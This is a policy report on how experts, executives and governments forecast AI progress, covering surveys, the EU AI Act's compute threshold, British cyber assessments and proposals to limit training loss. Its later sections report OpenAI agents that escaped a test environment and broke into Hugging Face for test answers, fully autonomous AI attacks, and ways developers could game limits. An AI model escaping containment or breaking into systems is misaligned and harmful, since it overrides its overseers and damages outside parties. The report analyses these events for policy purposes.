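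The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year to 2030, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years, and total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, to grow by 1.2% a year. Productivity by this measure grew by about 1% a year in the period before the survey, and the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for American legislators, expected about 0.8%. If AI accounts for the whole difference, the median economist expected it to add between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

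The table compares this with the executives' forecasts and two estimates that Yotzov and colleagues cite, one by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the other by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs. The executives' figures are their three-year forecasts divided by three.

| Whose estimate | Points AI adds to productivity growth each year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | at most 0.07 | total factor productivity |
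| Median economist, Karger and colleagues | about 0.2 to 0.4 | total factor productivity |
| Executives in four countries | about 0.5 | sales per employee |
| American executives | about 0.75 | sales per employee |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 1.5 | output per worker |

The measures differ, and sales per employee can rise just because a company buys more computers. The economists were also forecasting the whole economy, including an ageing workforce and trade wars that may offset AI's benefits. Even so, executives' expectations are well within the range of professional opinion, and there is no sign in these figures that they expect a much smaller economic effect than economists do.

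Economists most often explained their forecasts by pointing to slow and uneven diffusion, citing electrification, cars and personal computers. Economists who expect slow effects hold this view, so their agreement with executives is good evidence that the view is common, but not that it is right. Both groups could be wrong in the same way, as enthusiasts were when they underestimated AI companies' revenue for 2025.

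Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts in each scenario, which let them separate disagreement about AI capability from disagreement about its consequences. Most of the disagreement about the long-run economy was about the consequences. Even with rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while AI professionals expected 5.3%. An executive who shares the economists' view of diffusion could therefore accept all of METR's measurements and change the company's plan very little.

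Small differences in growth still matter over decades. An economy growing 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under their rapid scenario than in the economists' main forecast.

Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts (3%) finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and continent, which changed the results little, but they could not adjust for interest in AI. Economists willing to spend a day on AI forecasts may well take AI more seriously than their colleagues.

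### Security practitioners and the arrival of human-level AI

The most detailed recent evidence on officials concerns national security. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, invited 350 people to take a survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 111 completed it. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports that 87% had worked for the American government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former senior officials, diplomats and retired generals.

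About 17% of those with government experience, roughly 16 people, had worked in or for Congress. Some were staff rather than members, and the institute published only combined results, so the survey provides little evidence about legislators.

The median respondent expected human-level AI by 2032, with 63% expecting it by then and 80% by 2035. The median date for AI that significantly surpasses people in every field was 2038, though 20 respondents thought that would never happen.

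At almost the same time, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster 2047. The security practitioners therefore expected it much sooner than the specialists did. If officials were simply slow to learn about AI, one would expect the opposite.

But the two surveys were about different kinds of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much as the people it replaced, and a majority of the panel had to agree that it existed.

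Suppose that in 2033 a company sells an AI system that is better than most lawyers, programmers and doctors but worse than most negotiators. Many security practitioners would say that human-level AI had arrived, but the system would not meet LEAP's definition because it was weak in one occupation. A system that was better at everything but cost ten times as much as a person would not meet it either.

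The median date of 2050 also assumes that the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. An overall chance of 50% therefore corresponds to 62.5% of the conditional probability, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts' answers put 50% of the conditional probability before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it widens the gap between the two surveys.

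Differences in definition may not explain the whole gap. In an earlier survey, which Karger and colleagues cite, 2,778 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2047 for when AI would outperform people at all tasks. That definition is also demanding, and the date is close to LEAP's. Only a survey that gave both definitions to the same people could show how many of the 18 years come from wording.

Selection bias probably explains part of the rest. The institute recruited people through its professional networks, asked them to suggest others, and paid $150 for each completed survey. It acknowledges that people who see AI as an important policy issue may be overrepresented. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree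 that it can be done safely. If all 239 people who did not take part had expected a later date, the share expecting human-level AI by 2032 would have been about 20% instead of 63%.

The executive panels are probably less skewed towards people interested in AI. The American and British central banks had recruited their unpaid respondents to answer regular questions about sales and jobs, so an executive with no interest in AI was much more likely to take part than an equally uninterested official.

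Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite the AI Futures Project, which is known for predicting very fast progress, and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone. LEAP's experts and superforecasters, who are also professionals, disagree. The survey is good evidence that a group of experienced security officials expects very fast change, but it cannot show how common that expectation is in government.

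### Nine months of revisions

Repeated surveys can show whether people change their minds as AI improves. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists how important AI would be by 2040, using the ten-level Technological Richter Scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, while level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

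| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among experts, the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. But 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

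Like specialists, British executives raised their expectations over a similar period. Between early 2025 and the following winter, their forecast of AI's three-year effect on productivity rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the job cut they expected grew from 0.8% to 1.4%. The LEAP public's answers hardly changed, even though the best AI time horizon grew several times over in that period.

Small revisions can be reasonable, since an expert who had already expected rapid progress in 2025 had no reason to change a forecast for 2040 when that progress arrived. A single revision isn't enough to tell whether the groups were underreacting, but several upward revisions in a row would suggest that they were, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko found with inflation forecasters.

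### Officials who doubt their own institutions

The security survey provides much stronger evidence about readiness than about dates. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Among the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents named speed of response, 48% legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% coordination between government and companies.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe near-universal agreement among respondents that the security community underestimates the pace of AI. They had asked for the most significant gap in the community's understanding, which made such complaints likely. Respondents were also mostly judging colleagues rather than themselves, and people who work on AI may underestimate how much others know. But the respondents' descriptions match what researchers who study organisations would expect. Some said colleagues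 were only now starting conversations that specialists had begun years earlier, and others said the government was months behind the state of the art.

Other answers supported the critics of hype. Respondents worried that officials without technical expertise could not tell sales claims from facts and that the government had no independent way to test the systems it bought. One said leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard AI is to integrate into military equipment.

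Respondents split evenly over whether reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. They also doubted that their institutions would act on a warning, and several pointed out that the government has no framework for turning a warning into a decision. Among the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope, and 48% said regaining control would depend entirely on how the system was built.

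Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked people how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and what level of risk they considered acceptable. Of the 56 who gave usable answers to both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the acceptable level. This finding needs some care because the 61% represents only about 34 people, less than a third of the sample. The answers also fell into broad ranges, and 16% of the 56 chose the same range for both questions.

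The institute closed the survey six days before OpenAI published its account of how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The respondents' worries about control therefore predated the most widely reported incident of the year. A House subcommittee then asked OpenAI for a briefing, and several state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. These sensible first steps gathered information but did not yet change any rules.

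Foreign policy experts are similarly pessimistic about governments. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* in July 2026. Looking ahead to 2035, only 5% of respondents thought domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. The respondents were informed outsiders rather than serving officials, so their answers don't show what governments think of themselves.

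The same experts disagreed about how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI would spread. Some 46% expected it to remain with a few companies or states, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens. The council attributes the split to different views about whether developers will keep needing ever more computing power. The experts' doubts about institutions evidently did not depend on agreement about how AI would develop.

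Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed American local officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Many felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and training could partly supply the information they lacked. Security practitioners in 2026, by contrast, felt well informed. They complained about procurement, legal authority and a lack of staff who could test AI systems, and better forecasts would do little to solve those problems.

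In their foreword to the security survey, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute, cite the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall's view that misjudging your own institution's ability to adapt is more dangerous than misjudging an adversary. By that standard, officials can be right about the pace of AI and still make the more dangerous mistake if they assume their department will have time to react.

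### Questions that would separate the views

None of these surveys asked executives, officials and specialists the same questions. Executives answered questions about their own companies, economists about the national economy, and security practitioners about a loosely defined kind of AI. A better survey would ask all three groups what AI can do now, what it will soon be able to do, and how much difference that would make to a typical company.

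If executives forecast capability well but expected small effects, economists who expect slow change would have their best evidence yet that leaders understand the pace. If executives forecast large savings that their companies then failed to achieve, that would support the critics of hype. The organisers would need to choose officials at random from staff lists, report how many declined, and ask legislators separately.

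Better data on AI use would also help. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that AI developers publish how widely companies deploy their tools and how often people use them for different kinds of work. It also notes that most studies of AI's effect on productivity have tested tools well behind the best available. Without such data, it is hard to tell whether a manager who reports no effect is describing the limits of AI or only those of an old tool that few staff use.

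Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. The three-year forecast period for the first joint wave ends between November 2028 and January 2029. Comparing each firm's forecast with its own result would then show whether executives who expected no gain, and those who expected more than 5%, were right. The test would be more informative if executives could write in a number, because expected gains of 6% and 60% currently count as the same answer.

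## Two official estimates tested by events: the EU AI Act and Britain's cyber assessments

Officials seldom publish estimates about AI that anyone can check later, but enough has happened to check two of them. The European Commission made one indirectly in April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act, which assumed a particular kind of AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the spy agency GCHQ that advises the country on digital security, made the other in assessments published in 2024 and 2025, which stated probabilities.

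### A law built around uses

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It borrowed the structure of EU rules for products such as toys and lifts, under which a manufacturer states what a product is for and shows that it is safe for that purpose. The obligations for an AI system likewise depended on its "intended purpose". The proposal banned a few purposes, such as social scoring by governments. An annex listed eight areas, including recruitment, education and policing, in which an AI system could count as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system would have to test and document it before selling it. Providers of chatbots would only have to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine.

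The officials who drafted the proposal expected AI to change, so they gave the Commission the power to add uses to the annex without a new law, provided the uses fell within the eight areas. But they made no provision for a model without a particular purpose. Suppose a small company built a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a language model that could also write poems and summarise contracts. The company would have had to vouch for a model it had not trained and could not inspect, while the model's developer would have had almost no obligations.

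Such models already existed. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in May 2020, eleven months before the proposal. But the Commission held its public consultation between February and June 2020, so the people who answered it had almost no chance to try GPT-3 first. Research on organisations best explains why the Commission started from an outdated picture of what AI could do. Its information aged while officials turned it into legal text. Those officials also knew product safety well and were likely to see AI as one more product, as Cohen and Levinthal would predict. The 2050 date that von der Leyen recalled in her 2025 budget speech came from the same period.

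In the Commission's defence, few companies sold anything based on GPT-3 in early 2021, and the model could do little that would have justified separate rules.

### How general-purpose AI entered the negotiations

Governments noticed the gap a year before ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, where the member states negotiate, drafted an article to leave most general-purpose AI outside the law. France, the next chair, proposed duties instead. The position the Council agreed on 6 December 2022 would require general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk products to meet some of the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would choose later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to affect the text.

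ChatGPT changed the European Parliament's position. In June 2023 its members voted for duties on the developers of large models, regardless of how the models were used. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing these duties with codes of conduct. Mistral, a French developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, had argued against binding rules. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after more than 36 hours of talks over three days. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them. Developers of models that posed a "systemic risk" would also have to test them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

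| Date | Step | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 |
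| December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk uses apply, after postponement | 79 |

Duties on general-purpose models therefore began a little over 51 months after the proposal. On METR's long-run trend, in which time horizons double every 196 days, they grew about 250-fold in that period. GPT-5, released five days after the duties began, had a two-hour horizon. The same trend puts the best models of April 2021 at about half a minute.

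But most of the delay came from ordinary legal procedure, and 51 months is quick for a large EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, took 76 months from proposal to application. Of the AI Act's 51 months, about 32 went on negotiation, nearly eight on legal checks, translation and formal votes, and twelve on giving companies notice. If the Commission had included general-purpose models from the start, negotiators might have saved some months of argument, but the other steps would have taken just as long.

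The early misjudgement had more effect on how carefully the EU wrote the rules. The Commission's detailed study of the likely costs and benefits of its 2021 proposal did not cover duties on general-purpose models. Negotiators settled the rules for the most powerful AI in the last months, while also arguing about police use of face recognition.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act's negotiators needed a way to tell which models pose a systemic risk, and they chose the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. In December 2023 the Commission thought this covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold.

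A fixed threshold becomes outdated at a predictable rate when the quantity it limits grows by a constant factor. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold each year. At 4.5-fold growth, the largest training runs used about 12 times as much computing power when the duties began as when negotiators chose the threshold, and 54 times as much when the Commission gained the power to fine.

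Better methods have the opposite effect. Epoch AI has also estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer in August 2026 could match a December 2023 model that needed 10^25 operations with about 5 × 10^23, a twentieth of the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this effect in 2024 with its V3 model, which competed with the best publicly available models. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about a third of the threshold.

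So the threshold now covers models far behind the frontier, and a developer can stay below it with a model that would have alarmed the negotiators of 2023. The number of operations is also a poor guide to skills that a model gains after its main training run, or by using more computation on each question.

The negotiators foresaw some of this and did not assume that growth would stop. They let the Commission change the threshold, designate smaller models, and exempt a larger one if its developer shows that it is not dangerous. The weakness is that each correction depends on an official noticing the problem and acting, and the law sets no schedule for this.

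### The postponements

The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed to delay them until December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change, but the Commission published the code of practice explaining those duties in July 2025, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began.

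Unfinished standards and lobbying explain the postponements well enough, and a misjudgement of AI's pace did not cause them. European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards that companies needed to comply. The heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, and the American government had criticised the EU's technology rules.

Economists who expect slow change would add that the delay may do little harm. A rule on AI that ranks job applicants has to keep up with employers' adoption of such tools, which takes years, rather than with the release of new models. But this argument doesn't apply to rules on the models themselves, because a model can cause harm before many organisations use it.

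Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents on 16 July 2026, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models 17 days later, on 2 August. That gap is the most concrete evidence that the enforcement date mattered, but the Commission might have had little to enforce even with the power. The duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, and one of the models involved was unreleased. The drafters had assumed that a model becomes a risk to outsiders when its developer releases it. Agents that escape during internal testing contradict that assumption, and earlier enforcement would not have changed it.

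### What the NCSC forecast

The NCSC's assessments are easier to check against events because their terms for probability have numerical ranges. British intelligence analysts use a shared scale in which "unlikely" means a chance of 25% to 35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, "likely" 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covered the next two years. The NCSC thought it almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It expected AI to help most with deceiving people, for instance by producing phishing messages without spelling mistakes. It expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help with moving through a network after breaking in, and novices none. It considered more advanced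 uses unlikely before 2025. The assessment assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI", and the NCSC wrote that this assumption needed regular review.

The NCSC published its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, 15 months later. Tech Monitor reported that the minister Pat McFadden presented it in May 2025 as a declassified intelligence assessment. The NCSC judged "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027" and added that skilled people would need to stay in the loop. The table compares this and other judgements in the assessment with what has happened.

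| Judgement in May 2025 | Stated chance | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes attacks more frequent and intense | at least 95% | Happened |
| Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws even faster | at least 95% | Probably happened |
| Criminals get around safeguards and turn security-testing tools to attack | 80% to 90% | Happened |
| Technical surprise | 55% to 75% | Happened |
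| Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | 40% to 50% | Unsettled |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | 25% to 35% | Disputed |

For several months the last judgement looked sound. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign, but that skilled people still stepped in at a handful of decisions.

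### The attacks of 2026

Then, within about four months, several parties reported cyberattacks with no human in the loop. In early July the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from break-in to the destruction of data, according to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, called an intrusion unlike anything the company had handled, because an autonomous AI system had driven it from start to finish. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* describes an August attack as the work of a tool assembled from eight AI models.

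In November Google's analysts also reported what they believed was the first fully automated AI cyberattack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that studied security updates to popular software, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked sites that had not yet installed them. The victims seemed to be French media, entertainment and education websites. There are four candidates for the first automated attack, so the term seems to have no agreed meaning.

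The Hugging Face case differs from the others because no criminal or spy planned it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards reduced. According to *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026), the models escaped the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to get them. They used previously unknown flaws. Hugging Face found that the models had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with its public models. The company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

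The NCSC was less alarmed by ordinary attacks. In its post of 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, across many sectors, but said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and gained no abilities from their tools that a typical attacker would lack. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's explanation that the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Attackers combined software designed for testing defences with cheap open models, much as the NCSC had predicted in 2025. One such tool was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

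### Whether the assessment failed

Whether the event the NCSC judged unlikely has happened depends on the meaning of "advanced", which the NCSC did not define. Google's case was automated from end to end, but the system attacked known flaws and left obvious traces. If "advanced" means better than a typical attacker could manage, neither that case nor the attacks in the NCSC's November post qualify, but the Hugging Face intrusion does. It came 14 months after the assessment, involved previously unknown flaws, and had no person directing it. On a strict reading the unlikely event therefore happened, though a company running a test caused it and the NCSC was writing about hostile states and criminals.

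The forecast may still have been well calibrated, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. The superforecasters were much further off on olympiad gold. The NCSC's other judgements have mostly held, including its central claim that AI would strengthen existing methods rather than create new ones. It also judged a technical surprise more likely than not, although it could not say what the surprise would be.

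The sentence that followed the probability is harder to defend, because the NCSC wrote that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop" without attaching a probability. A security manager who read "unlikely" in its everyday sense and then read that sentence would reasonably have planned for human attackers until 2027.

The NCSC misjudged the rate of progress. It knew what AI could do in May 2025 and expected it to improve. Extending METR's long-run trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon would have given about eight and a half hours at the start of 2027 and 31 hours at the end of that year. Breaking into a well-defended network takes skilled people days or weeks, so "unlikely" was a fair conclusion from that trend. But METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Exponential growth bias is the closest of the four explanations, though compounding correctly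 at the old rate would not have prevented the mistake, as in Cotra's case.

Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how sharply the pace had changed. AISI builds simulated company networks and sets models to attack them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier network. AISI then spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no way in left on purpose. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards disabled.

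| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). So specialists who test these models were surprised too, by models released within months of each other.

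Nobody was defending the test network, which was smaller than most companies' networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports. It also told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier was now probably out of date, and by that standard its own assessment of May 2025 was too.

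### What the mistake cost Britain

The NCSC corrected itself quickly. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and the NCSC published its new advice 18 days later, on 1 December. Advice is much easier to change than a law, but the government's ability to test models before their release also helped. The NCSC's regular reports are slower. Its annual review, published on 3 November, covered the year to the end of August and so missed the rise in AI-assisted attacks that began in September. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives the review's totals as 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of which the NCSC rated as nationally significant.

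Organisations mainly lost time to prepare. The NCSC now asks them to install updates on internet-facing systems within hours, whereas Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security certificate, allows 14 days for critical updates. A company that relied on the 2025 forecast had no particular reason to rebuild its procedures for the faster standard before 2027, and a hospital or a water company can't do so in a month.

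A better forecast would probably have changed little, because organisations were already ignoring simpler warnings. Most successful attacks in the annual review began with known flaws, stolen passwords or deceived staff. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blamed companies that had kept obsolete systems running to save money. The NCSC's technology chief had written in 2025 that engineers knew how to build secure products but companies lacked the commercial incentive to do so. Ministers had also heard since January 2024 that more and worse attacks were almost certain.

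The review also announced £70 million for a national centre that will use AI to find weaknesses, and £60 million for the first phase of a network of defensive AI agents. Together that is less than 1% of the £14.7 billion that attacks cost British organisations each year, by the government's estimate. Most of that damage did not involve AI, so the case for spending more did not depend on predicting the pace of AI progress correctly.

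The NCSC's current forecasts could miss in the same direction. The agency thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. It still expects hostile states and criminals to use AI more to scale up existing methods than to find new flaws, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Otto reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws under attack in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and eight per month in 2025. A single month proves little, and Google's figures do not show how many of the flaws attackers found with AI. If the count stays that high, the NCSC will have to revise its judgement about new flaws as well.

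## Can governments prepare without knowing the pace?

The NCSC's forecast was out of date in little more than a year, but the agency took only 18 days to issue new advice in response to a government test. Officials can prepare for AI by trying to forecast it better or by writing rules that work at any pace of progress. People who agree about the risks disagree about which approach matters more.

### How long a rule takes

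The table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow while a government puts a measure into effect, at each of the three doubling times METR has published.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC advice, from the end of AISI's tests | 18 days | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| White House accord, from signing to first deadline | 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
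| Revision of American chip export rules, 2022 to 2023 | 12 months | 3.6 times | 7 times | 17 times |
| New York's RAISE Act, from introduction to application | 22 months | 11 times | 35 times | 180 times |

Growth on this scale makes some parts of a rule obsolete but not others. A duty to report a serious incident within 15 days works equally well whether AI advances quickly or slowly, so legislators can pass it without estimating the pace. A list of dangerous abilities, or a number that separates the most powerful models from the rest, starts to go out of date as soon as officials write it down. Legislators who adopt one are relying on an estimate of the pace, even if nobody states it.

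### Triggers

With a trigger, officials agree in advance what they will do once AI reaches a certain point, so they don't have to predict when it will. They choose something to measure, set a threshold, and decide who takes the measurement.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the American research organisation RAND, suggests that planners who assume slow progress should reconsider if, for example, AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or does more than half of AI research. The RAND researchers also suggest that security measures should respond to what AI can do, while help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear. Their report, most of which language models drafted under their direction, reviews other people's work and doesn't test any such trigger in practice. It also proposes only that planners reconsider, which a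 busy ministry can postpone.

When measurements are uncertain, the wording of a trigger matters. Suppose a government had set a trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was about 12 hours, but Cotra notes that the uncertainty interval reached 66 hours. A trigger based on the best estimate would not have fired, but one designed to fire as soon as testers could not rule out 40 hours would have. At METR's doubling times, the best estimate would take five to 11 months to rise from 12 hours to 40, so the choice of wording could matter as much as a large forecasting error.

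Anthropic used the more cautious wording in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Because Anthropic wrote the threshold, took the measurement and chose the action, a government that relies on such a trigger has to trust the company at every step.

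### Text prediction as a yardstick

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed an industry-wide trigger. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores for how well its models predict text and suggested that developers agree on limits, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

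A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining it reads a great deal of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Pretraining loss measures only the prediction, on text that the model has not seen:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

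Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. So far, OpenAI has proposed what to measure, but not a complete trigger. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it did not say where that limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that did not.

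Developers and safety researchers would still need to know the pace under such a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose developers agreed on a limit 0.05 below the loss of the best current model. They would reach it in 27 months at the old rate and in less than four at the new one. Safety researchers would have to finish their monitoring tools in that time. If they needed a year, they would finish 15 months early at the old rate and eight months late at the new one. If the tools were late, a company bound by the limit would have to stop and wait, which makes the limit useful but also expensive and tempting to break.

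It is also unclear whether the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast fall in loss may be a one-off. Broader capability indexes show no comparable break. To explain this gap, METR suggested on 5 December that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis that it has reviewed less than its usual reports.

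### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

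Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily respond by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. He thinks companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater danger that models learn behaviour nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, the practice settings in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

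Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but an analysis from the AI Futures Project reaches similar conclusions about gaming. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite. No upper limit on predictive skill would restrict it. Auditors would notice this trick, but to detect subtler ones they would have to read the training data and methods. Even an honest auditor would sometimes be unsure whether a company was gaming the limit, for example if it began training models to predict several tokens at once.

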